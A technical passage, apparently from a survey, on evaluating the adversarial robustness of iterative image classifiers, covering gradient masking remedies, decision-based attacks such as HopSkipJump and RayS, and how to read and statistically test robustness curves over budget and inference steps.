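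Summing the losses makes sense when the attacker doesn't know the readout step, or when the network averages its answers. If only one step counts, the attacker uses part of the budget on outputs nobody reads. The sum can also favour whichever step has the largest scores. In the two-dimensional network, with input (0.2, 1) and an L2 budget of 0.9, minimising the sum of the raw scores at step 1 and in the limit flips the class only in the limit, while attacking step 1 alone flips both. The clipped margin of Carlini and Wagner helps because a step stops contributing to the gradient once it is misclassified by a margin of κ, so the gradient then comes only from the remaining steps.

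*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) directly compares transfer attacks with an attack through a shortened loop. The defence modifies each image for 20 steps before classifying it. The underlying classifier alone has a robust accuracy of 63.0% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255.

| How the attacker built the perturbations | Robust accuracy with the 20-step defence |
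| --- | --- |
| Static copy, clean image returned when the attack failed | 69.2% |
| Static copy, best perturbation kept even when the attack failed | 65.9% |
| Through 5 steps of the defence | 61.1% |

The defence seems to add six points on the first line and subtract two on the last. The first two lines differ because of a default setting in the attack software, which returns the unaltered image whenever it can't fool the static copy. Those images were hardly an attack on the full defence. The 5-step attack also used both of the gradient remedies described below, so the shorter loop only partly explains its success, but the result does show that an attacker can build perturbations on a quarter of the loop and use them against the whole.

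No option is reliably best, so a careful evaluator runs several and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) recommend this per-image scoring in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. If one attack breaks half of the images and another breaks the other half, robust accuracy is zero, although each attack alone would give 50%.

### Masked gradients

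Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a 2018 conference and found that seven depended on masked gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. They sorted the causes of masking into three groups, and iterative networks are prone to all three.

- Gradients vanish or explode when a loop is unrolled.
- Gradients are missing or wrong where the update contains a hard threshold, rounding or a discrete choice. The code can have the same effect: to attack one defence, Croce and colleagues had to change its published implementation so that gradients could flow through the optimisation step.
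- Gradients are noisy where the network uses randomness, for instance in its starting state, so that a gradient computed for one random draw misleads the attacker about the next.

*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic et al., 2022) argues that a checklist isn't enough to rule out gradient masking, because the five usual warning signs don't cover every case.

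Attackers use **backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA)** when part of a network has missing or useless gradients. They run the real network in the forward pass, but replace that part with a similar smooth function in the backward pass. One defence used hard thresholds to encode each colour value as a row of zeros and ones. Its designers' own attack left 50% accuracy at a budget of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues replaced each threshold with a ramp in the backward pass and cut accuracy to 1% at half that budget. Using the replacement in the forward pass as well amounts to attacking a different network, and in their tests it worked far less well or not at all.

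If a process g returns something close to its input, the simplest replacement for it when computing gradients is the identity, which treats the derivative of g as 1. PixelDefend, an early iterative defence, uses a generative model to move an image step by step towards more probable images before classification. Its designers reported 46% accuracy at a budget of 0.031. They dismissed an end-to-end attack because unrolling the process would take too much computation and its gradients would vanish. Athalye and colleagues used the identity instead of unrolling and cut accuracy to 9%. The identity would also work in the tanh example, since it correctly indicates that lowering x lowers z.

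The approximation gets worse as a loop gets longer, because each step can move the state further from the input and the identity function leaves out that movement. Croce and colleagues dealt with this when attacking a purification defence by averaging the classifier's gradients over the intermediate images, which pushes the whole path towards misclassification. Robust accuracy fell from a reported 51.02% to 3.7%. However, the reported figure came from a single-step attack on the static copy, while theirs came from 1,000 attack steps, so averaging accounts for only part of the drop.

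The identity also needs an output of the same kind as the input. PixelDefend meets this condition because it turns images into images, but the state of most recall networks is a set of internal activations. In that case, the attacker can treat part of the computation as fixed. Croce and colleagues did this when attacking a defence that optimises small corrections to each layer's activations. They let the defence find its corrections, held them constant and differentiated only the final pass through the classifier. This gradient reduced robust accuracy to 9.5%, compared with 34.5% for attacks transferred from the static copy, with 20 attack steps and a budget of 2/255 in both cases.

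**Expectation over transformation (EoT)** deals with randomness. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced it to make images that stay adversarial from different angles and distances. The attacker optimises the average loss over the random draws r and estimates its gradient from S fresh samples at each attack step:

∇ℓ ≈ (1/S) · sum over s of ∇ℓ(x + δ; r_s).

The noise in this average shrinks with the square root of S, so halving it takes four times as many samples. With ten samples per attack step, Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy of a defence that randomly switches off neurons to 0% at a budget of 0.031. The attack must draw new samples at each step. Another defence, which randomly resizes and pads each image, kept 32.8% accuracy when its designers tested it with an attack optimised against a small, fixed set of patterns. Athalye and colleagues found that those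 perturbations had overfitted to the chosen patterns, and averaging over the full distribution reduced accuracy to zero.

Neither remedy removes the need to adapt attacks to each defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks, and no single strategy would have worked on all of them. An attack can also start from an image that the network already assigns to the target class. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, start there and follow the decision boundary towards the clean image, because gradients are most likely to be reliable near the boundary. On one adversarially trained digit classifier, their targeted attack needed a median L2 change of 1.70, against 4.79 for the Carlini-Wagner attack. All six test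 models were single-pass networks, so it is an open question how reliable boundary gradients remain through a long loop.

### Spending a limited computation budget

With ten random samples per attack step, a 1,000-step attack on a 16-step network takes 160,000 forward inference steps per image, compared with 16,000 for a single sample. Evaluators are then tempted to use fewer attack steps as the loop gets longer, which would make a network look more robust at high step counts only because the attack was weaker. Athalye and colleagues object to such limits because a network is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one but succeeds equally often.

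For the same amount of computation, an attack through 5 inference steps can run four times as many attack steps as an attack through 20. Hou, Gao and Liu (2026), in *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*, instead reduce the computation within the attack steps. They estimate that PGD with 20 to 100 attack steps takes 40 to 200 times as much computation as one ordinary classification. In an 18-layer image classifier, they found that activations soon change very little from one attack step to the next, so much of this computation is repeated. Their attack selects layer by layer what to recompute and reuses stored activations elsewhere. Reuse blocks the flow of gradients, so they supply a substitute gradient for the backward pass.

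Stopping an attack early is a special case of such a schedule, in which every layer runs up to some attack step and none runs after it. The best layer-by-layer schedule therefore can't be weaker than the best early stop that uses the same compute. Brute-force search for it is infeasible, because 20 attack steps on 18 layers allow 2³⁶⁰ schedules, and unrolling a loop multiplies the number of layers. An iterative network may also offer less to reuse. If its loop amplifies small differences, a slight change in δ can alter the late states greatly even when the early ones barely change.

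## Attacks that see only the network's decision

A decision-based attacker uses only the network's labels, so the attack can work even when gradients are useless. In the network z(t+1) = tanh(3z(t)), for example, the gradient at x = 0.2 rounds to zero after 40 steps. But an attacker who knows one input of the other class, say x = −0.5, can query the midpoint between the two inputs, keep the half in which the label changes, and repeat. Ten queries locate the boundary to within 0.001, whether the network runs for 1 step or 40.

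An image has thousands of values instead of one, so the attacker also has to find a good direction to search in.

### The Boundary Attack

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the first decision-based attack that worked on large image classifiers. It starts from an image that already has the wanted label, however different it looks, and moves it towards the original. For a targeted attack, this can be any image that the network assigns to the target class. For an untargeted attack, random noise will do, as long as the network doesn't give it the original's label. The attacker then repeats three moves:

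1. Shift the current image a short way in a random direction, keeping its distance from the original constant, and query the network.
2. If the label is still the wanted one, move slightly towards the original and query again.
3. Keep the new image if the label has survived both moves, and otherwise go back.

Where the boundary is nearly flat, about half of the sideways shifts should keep the label. If far fewer do, the attacker shortens them. The attack has converged when the moves towards the original have shrunk to zero.

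In one targeted run, Brendel and colleagues started from a photograph of a Dalmatian and moved towards one of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, a person would see only the cat, but the network still classified the image as a Dalmatian. The final perturbations were nearly as small as those of the Carlini-Wagner attack, but finding them took far more computation. On a 50-layer ImageNet classifier, an untargeted attack run to convergence used 1.2 million forward passes per image, compared with 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes for Carlini-Wagner.

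### HopSkipJump

The Boundary Attack discards every failed move, although a failure also carries information about where the boundary lies. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, used the labels of all the probes to estimate the boundary's normal, the direction perpendicular to it. Let φ be +1 when an image has the wanted label and −1 when it does not. Around the current image x_k, the attacker draws B random unit vectors u_b, queries the network at distance r along each, and computes

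n = (1 / (B − 1)) · sum over b of (φ(x_k + r·u_b) − φ̄) u_b,

where φ̄ is the average of φ over the probes. Directions that lead into the target class count positively and the others negatively, so the sum points into the target class. Subtracting φ̄ reduces the noise when x_k lies slightly off the boundary and most probes land on one side. Attack step k then runs as follows:

1. Search by repeated halving between the current image and the original x, and stop just on the target side of the boundary.
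2. Estimate the normal with B = 100√k probes.
3. Move a distance ‖x_k − x‖ / √k along the normal, halving this distance until the new image has the target label.

For an L∞ budget, the attacker moves along the sign of the estimate instead. Chen and colleagues set r to the current distance divided by the number of input values, and they also made the precision of the binary search depend on the image size. On a 32 × 32 colour image, each L2 search takes about 18 queries. The probes use most of the queries, and a total of 10,000 allows only about 26 attack steps.

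Using the information from failed probes makes a large difference. In targeted attacks on a classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs, the median L2 distance after 5,000 queries was 0.41 for HopSkipJump and 5.91 for the Boundary Attack. After 20,000 queries, the distances were 0.21 and 0.59. *Triangle Attack* (2021) argues that an attack doesn't need to return to the boundary at every step. Its own attack doesn't, and its success rate fell when the researchers added binary searches, because those queries were more useful elsewhere.

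### RayS and the problem of the first direction

Gradient attacks with an L∞ budget usually end at a corner of the allowed box, where every colour value has moved by the full ε up or down. *RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) therefore searches only over sign patterns s, which assign +1 or −1 to each value. It looks for the pattern with the smallest radius r at which the network mislabels x + r·s. The search starts with +1 everywhere. It flips the signs of the whole image, then of each half, each quarter and so on, and keeps every flip that reduces r.

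Most flips need only one query. The attacker tests the new pattern at the current best r and drops it if the label is still correct. Otherwise, the attacker runs a binary search for the smaller radius. This test can miss a ray that enters a wrong class and leaves it before r. Against an undefended ImageNet classifier, with a perturbation budget of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries, untargeted RayS succeeded on 99.8% of images and HopSkipJump on 19.9%.

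A targeted version of RayS is harder to start than the Boundary Attack or HopSkipJump. Those attacks can begin at any image of the target class, because the straight line from the original to that image ends in the target class. RayS uses only the sign of each pixel's difference between the two images, so its ray may miss the target class. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *GuidedRay* that sign patterns taken from a target-class image reached the class about 40% of the time on CIFAR-10. Two tests on ImageNet gave 10% and 47%.

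To fix this, they vary the target-class image with noise, rotation, cropping and colour changes, test each pattern with one query, and start RayS from the first that works. Within 5,000 queries and a perturbation budget of 0.03, this reached the target on 81.0% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 51.8% for HopSkipJump and 38.9% for RayS started from +1 everywhere. On ImageNet, with a loose perturbation budget of 0.2, success rose from 40.2% to 77.4% when the attacker had 30 target-class images instead of one. Targeted success rates therefore depend heavily on the starting images, so comparisons between networks or inference steps should use the same ones.

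### Attacks that also see scores

With access to scores, an attacker can tell whether a change helped even when the label stays the same. Two common methods estimate a gradient from these scores and then follow it as PGD would. In SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), the attacker draws random sign patterns v_i and computes

g = average over i of [ℓ(x + c·v_i) − ℓ(x − c·v_i)] / (2c) · v_i,

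where ℓ is the loss and c the size of the probe. NES (natural evolution strategies) does nearly the same with normally distributed random directions. Both take two queries per direction. The Square attack does without a gradient estimate: it places random square patches on the image and keeps those that improve the loss.

Attacks need far fewer queries when they can see the network's scores as well as its decision. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) ran targeted NES attacks on an ImageNet classifier with a perturbation budget of 0.05. The attacks needed a median of 11,550 queries with access to all the probabilities and 2.7 million with access only to labels. In the label-only case, they used the share of randomly perturbed copies that kept the target label as a substitute score.

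SPSA also works where the loop is too long for backpropagation. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues used it on a version of the purification defence PixelDefend in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018). At a budget of 8/255, accuracy was 75% under a transfer attack and 10% under SPSA, close to the 9% that Athalye and colleagues reached with the identity approximation.

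Score-based attacks can still fail on a saturated network. In the tanh example, the scores for probes at 0.15 and 0.25 are equal to within rounding error after 40 steps, so the estimated gradient is zero. Saturation does not affect the binary search, which uses only labels.

Researchers have also attacked iterative networks with these methods, applying SPSA to the sequential attention model of Zoran and colleagues, HopSkipJump to predictive coding networks, Square to equilibrium networks, and NES to networks that estimate motion between video frames.

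### From distances to success rates

The Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump and RayS search for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's decision, as the Carlini-Wagner attack does, and return a distance for each image. For a budget ε in the same norm, the success rate is the share of images whose distance is at most ε. One run therefore gives the success rate at every budget, unless the attack stops as soon as the distance falls below a particular ε.

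Each distance is only an upper bound on the true distance, and it can be far too high when the attack makes few queries. Chen and colleagues measured these median L∞ distances for targeted HopSkipJump on three undefended classifiers.

| Dataset | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.134 | 0.028 | 0.010 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.242 | 0.124 | 0.019 |
| ImageNet | 0.329 | 0.219 | 0.091 |

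At a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, the success rate on CIFAR-10 is below 50% after 1,000 queries and above 50% after 5,000. On ImageNet it is still below 50% after 20,000 queries, although a targeted gradient attack needs an average change of only about 0.01. Someone who saw only the HopSkipJump result would overestimate the distance to the boundary about ninefold. Plotting the median distance against the number of queries helps catch this error, because a curve still falling at the end shows that the attack had not finished.

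### What repeated inference changes

Every query to an iterative network runs all its inference steps up to the readout step. Suppose an evaluator attacks 1,000 images with 10,000 queries each, on a network that takes 16 inference steps:

1,000 × 10,000 × 16 = 160 million inference steps.

On a network that runs 16 inference steps per query, a gradient attack with 1,000 attack steps per image needs 16 million forward inference steps to attack 1,000 images, plus the backward passes. The Boundary Attack, at 1.2 million queries per image, would need 19.2 billion. At 50,000 inference steps a second, HopSkipJump with 10,000 queries per image would take a little under an hour and the Boundary Attack about four and a half days. HopSkipJump's probes are independent, so they can run in a batch, but the 16 steps within each query have to run in sequence.

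A step curve multiplies the computation required. Separate attacks on readout steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 take 310 million inference steps in total. An evaluator who instead gives each readout step the same amount of computation can make 160,000 queries per image at step 1 but only 10,000 at step 16, so the distances at step 16 are more likely to be too high. Uesato and colleagues raised a related concern that PixelDefend's slow inference could hide weaknesses that a longer search would find.

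Each step needs its own attack because the decision boundary moves between steps. In the two-dimensional network with A = diag(0.9, 0), the nearest boundary point to the input (0.2, 1) at step 1 is (−0.4, 0.4). In the limit of many steps, this point lies 0.36 inside the other class. Probes from it shorter than 0.36 then all return the same label, so every term φ − φ̄ in HopSkipJump's estimate of the boundary normal is zero, and the estimate is zero too. The attacker has to find the boundary again with a new binary search before the probes are informative. The starting image must also have the target label at the attacked step, and an image with that label at step 8 may have another at step 1. Choosing starting images that have the target label at every step avoids this problem.

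If the evaluator can read every step's output and the chosen number of steps doesn't alter the computation, a single 16-step run also returns the labels at all earlier steps. The evaluator can then record the smallest successful perturbation found so far for each readout step without extra runs. The sizes of these perturbations are valid upper bounds on the minimum needed at each step, but the bounds are probably loose for steps that the attack did not target.

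Noise causes a different difficulty, since the same image can get different labels on different queries. In HopSkipJump, one wrong label during the binary search can leave the attacker far from the boundary. On a 28 × 28 image the search takes about 15 queries, so if 5% of labels are wrong, only 46% of searches are free of errors. Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, tested this on handwritten digits by changing labels at random. (They divided the L2 distances by the square root of the number of input values.)

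| Wrong labels | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, majority of 3 queries | PopSkipJump |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| 5% | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 10% | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.006 |

When 5% of the labels are wrong, the network looks almost four times as robust as it is. Taking a majority vote over three queries nearly eliminates this error at 5% noise, but not at 10%. PopSkipJump models the probability of each label along the search line as an S-shaped curve, estimates the noise from that curve, and adjusts the number of queries to match. Using this attack, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that randomised defences such as dropout and random cropping added almost no robustness.

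If an iterative network starts from a random state, the evaluator can fix the random seed to make the labels repeatable. The resulting perturbation may work only for that seed, so the evaluator needs to test it on new seeds.

Networks that halt adaptively can give inconsistent labels even without noise. If a network stops at the first step where it is confident enough, two almost identical images may stop at steps 3 and 7, and their labels then come from different boundaries. Repeating a query returns the same label each time, so a majority vote doesn't help. A binary search still finds a place where the label changes, but the probes around it may mix several boundaries, and the estimated normal may match none of them. PopSkipJump's S-shaped curve could also be a poor fit, because the label may change back and forth along the line. One way to separate the effects is to attack the network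 at a fixed number of steps and then test the perturbations with halting switched on.

### Agreement and disagreement with gradient attacks

Uesato and colleagues point out that any attack gives only a bound on robustness. A successful attack shows that a perturbation exists, even if other attacks missed it, but when an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. A decision-based attack can therefore show that a gradient attack failed to find an existing perturbation, provided that both use the same norm, budget, goal and readout step.

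Defensive distillation is a clear case. Brendel and colleagues found that the fast gradient sign method failed on distilled networks, while the Boundary Attack needed perturbations only about 8% larger than for ordinary networks on digit classification and about 50% larger on CIFAR-10. Chen and Gu found subtler cases among five networks trained on adversarial examples in different ways. These are the robust accuracies under untargeted attack at a budget of 0.031, with 100 steps for the gradient attacks and up to 40,000 queries for the decision-based ones.

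| Training method | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, margin | Square | HopSkipJump | RayS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard adversarial training | 50.6% | 51.5% | 52.7% | 76.8% | 54.0% |
| TRADES | 56.3% | 55.3% | 56.1% | 71.6% | 57.3% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 60.1% | 57.9% | 58.2% | 66.6% | 42.5% |
| Feature scattering | 70.4% | 54.8% | 55.3% | 70.0% | 44.5% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 75.3% | 68.9% | 69.0% | 70.5% | 46.9% |

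On the first two networks, RayS came within a few points of the gradient attacks without beating them. On the other three, it broke many images that both forms of PGD had missed, and the apparent advantage of those training methods disappeared. Such a gap can come from the choice of loss as well as from masked gradients. With feature scattering, switching PGD from cross-entropy to the margin loss closed about 16 of the 26 points.

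A failed attack is weak evidence of robustness. HopSkipJump left the first network with 76.8% accuracy, although PGD had already shown that the true figure was at most 50.6%. Agreement between two attacks can also be misleading. On the feature-scattering network, HopSkipJump and cross-entropy PGD differed by only 0.4 points, but both were at least 25 points too high. Square stayed within about a point of margin PGD on all five networks, including the three where both missed many adversarial examples. Chen and Gu attribute this to the loss that the two attacks share. Square could therefore reveal a broken gradient, but not a loss that is poorly suited to finding adversarial examples.

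Agreement between PGD and SPSA is stronger evidence when it holds on individual images. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, Uesato and colleagues measured 47% accuracy under PGD and 51% under SPSA, and SPSA succeeded and PGD failed on only 0.2% of images. They called this evidence "far from conclusive". *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports similarly close accuracies of 61.1% under PGD and 64.9% under SPSA, and the two attacks also reached similar final losses on most images.

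All these networks process an image in a single pass. In an iterative network, a cross-check at one readout step doesn't apply to the others, because gradients that are reliable at step 2 may be useless at step 16. If compute is limited, the last step is the best one to cross-check, since backpropagation passes through the most inference steps there.

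## How to read robustness curves over budget and over steps

An attack's success on an iterative network depends on the perturbation budget ε and the inference step t whose output is scored. The function success(ε, t) gives the share of attacked images on which an attack aimed at step t reaches its goal. Its graph is a surface, and published plots usually show slices through it. A budget curve varies ε at a fixed t, while a step curve varies t at a fixed ε.

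One slice can give a misleading picture of the surface. Take the two-dimensional network solved by hand earlier, with a test set of only its two example inputs, (1, 0.2) and (0.2, 1). A perfect attack would have these success rates:

| Budget | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 50% | 50% |

The network appears to become less robust as it runs when the budget is 0.6, but more robust when the budget is 0.9. Both step curves are correct, but each shows what happened to only one of the two inputs.

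A larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows, so a perfect attack's success can't fall as ε grows. If measured success does fall, the attack has missed perturbations that work at the larger budget. Over inference steps t, even a perfect attack's success can rise or fall. A falling step curve may reflect a real gain in robustness or an attack that gets weaker at later steps, and you can't tell which from the curve alone.

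Dong and colleagues recommend another plot, which shows accuracy against attack strength, meaning the number of attack steps or queries. It can distinguish a defence that falls to 0% accuracy after 10 attack steps from one that does so only after 100. It is easy to mistake for a step curve because the horizontal axis of either plot may be labelled "iterations".

### How attacks estimate a budget curve

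For each image and readout step, let d(t) be the size of the smallest perturbation that reaches the attacker's goal. A perfect attack with budget ε succeeds exactly when d(t) is no larger than ε, so

success(ε, t) = share of images with d(t) ≤ ε.

The budget curve is therefore the cumulative distribution of these distances. It crosses 50% at the median distance and is steepest where many images have similar distances.

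*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) defines a robustness curve for untargeted attacks. The curve starts at the clean error rate because it assigns distance zero to images that the network already misclassifies. The paper also defines a margin curve, which starts at zero because it counts an image only when a perturbation changes the network's answer, whether or not that answer was correct. Both curves plot errors and rise with ε. Other researchers plot robust accuracy, which falls as ε increases.

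Minimum-distance attacks estimate d directly. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, approximate the decision boundary by a plane and move the image onto it, with a pull towards the original image. Whenever the image crosses the real boundary, they move it a tenth of the way back to the original and continue from there. Pintor, Roli and colleagues, in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, run a gradient attack inside a ball that shrinks when the current image fools the network and grows when it doesn't.

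A fixed-budget attack such as PGD shows only whether it succeeds at one ε. To find d, the smallest ε at which the attack succeeds, Dong and colleagues run a binary search for each image. Ten halvings require ten complete attacks, so an evaluator may prefer a coarse grid of budgets for a model that runs for many steps. An image broken at 4/255 also counts as broken at 8/255, even if the attack at 8/255 failed, because the larger budget still allows the smaller perturbation.

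This way of counting is correct, but it removes a warning sign because the resulting curve can never dip. An evaluator using a fixed-budget attack should therefore look at the raw success rates before merging them. Curves from minimum-distance attacks can't dip either.

Attacks can only overestimate d. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) reduce the overestimate by running many minimum-distance attacks and keeping the smallest distance found for each image. On one ImageNet classifier with an L2 budget of 3, accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack, the usual set of four attacks, and 15.5% under an ensemble that used 12,000 forward and backward passes per image. Their attacks all use gradients, so they warn that the method isn't reliable for defences that mask gradients. For an iterative network, the evaluator should add attacks that work without gradients.

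Spending more computation on an attack can only lower a measured robust accuracy curve. Scionis and colleagues therefore reject a new defence without spending more computation on it if its curve after 4,000 passes is already lower than an established defence's curve after 12,000. The rule works less well for showing that a network gains robustness as it runs. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, so a higher figure at step 8 than at step 0 may only mean that the bound at step 8 is looser. Certified methods give lower bounds, though *RobustBench* (2020) notes that these are often far too low. To prove that the network is more robust at step 8, its certified accuracy there would have to exceed its accuracy under attack at step 0. Without such a proof, the case depends on evidence that the attack worked equally well at both steps.

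### Why one budget cannot rank two networks

Budget curves often cross. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, attacked the same small network after training it in several ways. These are its error rates on CIFAR-10 under an L∞ attack:

| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial training | 38% | 68% | 92% |
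| Provably robust loss | 43% | 57% | 73% |
| Maximum margin with adversarial training | 42% | 63% | 84% |
| Maximum margin for several norms | 54% | 74% | 91% |

Adversarial training ranks first at 1/255 and last at 8/255, and all three budgets are common in the literature. Risse and colleagues also proved that two curves can cross any number of times. For any two separate finite lists of budgets, they can construct data and two classifiers so that one classifier is more robust at every budget on the first list and the other is more robust at every budget on the second. Yet 12 of the 22 robustness papers they examined from three conferences in 2019 and 2020 reported results at a single budget.

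Rankings also change with the budget among much stronger networks. Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 defences at a range of L2 budgets, and 17 of them moved by at least five places. Rankings exaggerate small differences, since several defences can lie within a point of each other, but some reversals are large. Dong and colleagues found that TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, was more accurate than the standard version at a budget of 0.05 but less accurate at 0.15.

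The useful range of the budget axis depends on the data. Risse and colleagues measured the L∞ distance between the closest images of different classes and found 0.27 for CIFAR-10 but only 0.07 for a set of German traffic signs. Two images that are 0.07 apart have a midpoint 0.035 from each, and a classifier can give that midpoint only one label, so no classifier can be robust on both signs at a budget of about 9/255. If two curves cross only at budgets where many images have this problem, the crossing matters little in practice.

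The area under the curve summarizes robustness without requiring a choice of budget, but very different networks can have the same area. If robust accuracy eventually reaches zero, the area equals the smallest perturbation that causes an error, averaged over all images, with images that are already misclassified counted as zero. Suppose this perturbation is 1.5 for every image in network A, while in network B it is 0.5 for half of the images and 2.5 for the rest. Both areas are 1.5. At a budget of 1, an attacker can cause errors on none of the images in A and half of those in B. At a budget of 2, the attacker can cause errors on all of the images in A and half of those in B.

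Scionis and colleagues rank each defence by the area under its robustness curve, as a share of the area under the best curve that any mixture of the tested defences could achieve. Two of the CIFAR-10 defences they tested have almost equal L2 scores, 60.4% and 59.5%. At the usual budget of 0.5, the first has 58.9% robust accuracy and the second has 70.3%. Their curves cross at a larger budget. Scionis and colleagues advise choosing between defences by the part of the curve that matters for the application.

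### The same shift at three budgets

Even when curves don't cross, the choice of ε can make a change look important or trivial. The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose that the budget curve at each step is

success = ε⁴ / (ε⁴ + m⁴),

where m is the midpoint, the budget at which half of the attacks succeed. Let m be 1.0 at step 0 and 1.1 at step 8, so that the attacker needs 10% more budget at step 8 for the same success rate.

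| Budget ε | Success at step 0 (m = 1.0) | Success at step 8 (m = 1.1) | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 5.9% | 4.1% | 1.8 points |
| 1 | 50.0% | 40.6% | 9.4 points |
| 2 | 94.1% | 91.6% | 2.5 points |

A researcher would report a clear benefit from iteration after testing only ε = 1, but probably almost none after testing only ε = 2. The size of the relative change also depends on the metric. At ε = 2, robust accuracy rises by 2.5 points, from 5.9% to 8.4%, which is a relative increase of more than 40%. The attack success rate falls by the same 2.5 points, but that is a relative decrease of less than 3%.

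The fall also depends on how steep the curve is. The same shift in m lowers success at ε = 1 by 18 points if the exponent is 8 instead of 4, and by about 5 points if it is 2. So if iteration increases every distance by 10% in two networks, the one whose images have similar distances will show a larger effect at its midpoint than the one whose distances vary widely.

The horizontal shift, which is the extra budget the attacker needs for the same success rate, is more informative. Here it is 10% at every success rate. The odds of success (successes divided by failures) equal (ε/m)⁴, so moving the midpoint m divides them by 1.46 at every budget. Real curves may change shape as well as position, and then no single number describes the change. Plotting the budget curves for the first and last steps on the same axes would show such a change.

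### Four choices behind a step curve

Researchers often subtract the step-0 value from every point, so that the curve starts at zero and shows only the change. Choksi and colleagues plot their predictive coding networks' accuracy on noisy images this way. Subtraction makes it easier to compare networks that start from different levels, but it hides those levels. A fall in attack success from 98% to 93% produces the same curve as a fall from 10% to 5%, although the first attack still nearly always works and the second has lost half of its successes. If attack success starts at 5%, it can't fall by more than 5 points. Subtraction also adds the sampling error at step 0 to every later point. If measured success at step 0 is 3 points too high by chance, every later point looks 3 points better for the network, and readers can easily mistake this for a consistent benefit of iteration.

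In their attack experiments, Choksi and colleagues used only images that each network classified correctly at every step, so that clean errors didn't count as successful attacks. This selection removes every image on which iteration changed a right answer to a wrong one or the reverse. Suppose a network is correct on 80% of images at step 0, on 76% at step 8 and on 72% at both. The selection drops the 8% that iteration made wrong and the 4% it corrected, so the step curve can't show either effect. Testing more steps makes the selection stricter. Printing a clean accuracy curve over all images beside the step curve restores most of the missing information.

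Giving each image the same target class at every step lets the evaluator compare outcomes image by image, but it tests robustness only to that class. For example, the smallest perturbation that makes the model classify a wallet as a beaver might grow from 1.0 to 1.3 between steps 0 and 8, while the smallest one that produces any other wrong class shrinks from 0.8 to 0.6. The targeted curve over steps would then show a gain in robustness where an untargeted curve showed a loss. Repeating the experiment with several fixed targets per image, or adding an untargeted attack, would reveal the difference.

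Finally, the evaluator can choose ε near the midpoint of the budget curve, where a shift in the curve changes accuracy the most. Brendel and colleagues did this when comparing L∞ attacks. For each network and type of attack, they set ε so that the best attack left about 50% accuracy. This avoids budgets at which nearly every attack succeeds or fails. But it also hides how robust each network is, because a fragile network and a sturdy one both start at about 50%, so the step curve should be reported with the value of ε. The midpoint can also move as the network runs, so a budget that suits step 0 may be too small or too large by step 16. An evaluator who tries several budgets and publishes the one with the largest change will overstate the effect, since part of that change is luck. Choosing ε on a separate set of images prevents this.

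### Sampling error and paired comparisons

A success rate measured on a sample of n images has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true rate. At 50% success, the 95% interval is about ±10 percentage points for 100 images and ±3 for 1,000. With 100 images, the interval around a single point on the curve is therefore wider than the 9.4-point fall in the invented example.

A shift between steps is easiest to detect at the midpoint of the curve, where success is 50%, even though the standard error is largest there. With a separate set of 100 images for each step, the difference in success between steps 0 and 8 would have a standard error of 7.0 points at the midpoint (ε = 1), 3.6 at ε = 2 and 3.1 at ε = 0.5. The expected fall is 1.3 standard errors at ε = 1, but only 0.7 at ε = 2 and 0.6 at ε = 0.5. Even at the midpoint, an evaluator would need about 430 images per step for an 80%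 chance of detecting the shift.

Evaluators normally attack the same images at every step, so they can compare two steps with a more sensitive paired test, McNemar's test, which counts only the images whose outcome changed. If the step made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

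Suppose that an attack succeeds on 50 of 100 images at step 0 and on 41 at step 8, a net change of 9. Different sets of changes can produce this result:

| Success only at step 0 | Success only at step 8 | Net change | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 3 | 9 | 0.035 |
| 20 | 11 | 9 | 0.15 |

In the first row, 12 of the 15 changes go the same way, which would be unusual for a fair coin. In the second row, 20 of 31 do, which would be fairly common. Both rows have success rates of 50% and 41%, so a reader can't work out the significance from a plot of the step curve. A test that treated the two steps as separate samples would give p ≈ 0.20 in both cases and miss the effect in the first row. The paper therefore needs to report the number of changes in each direction.

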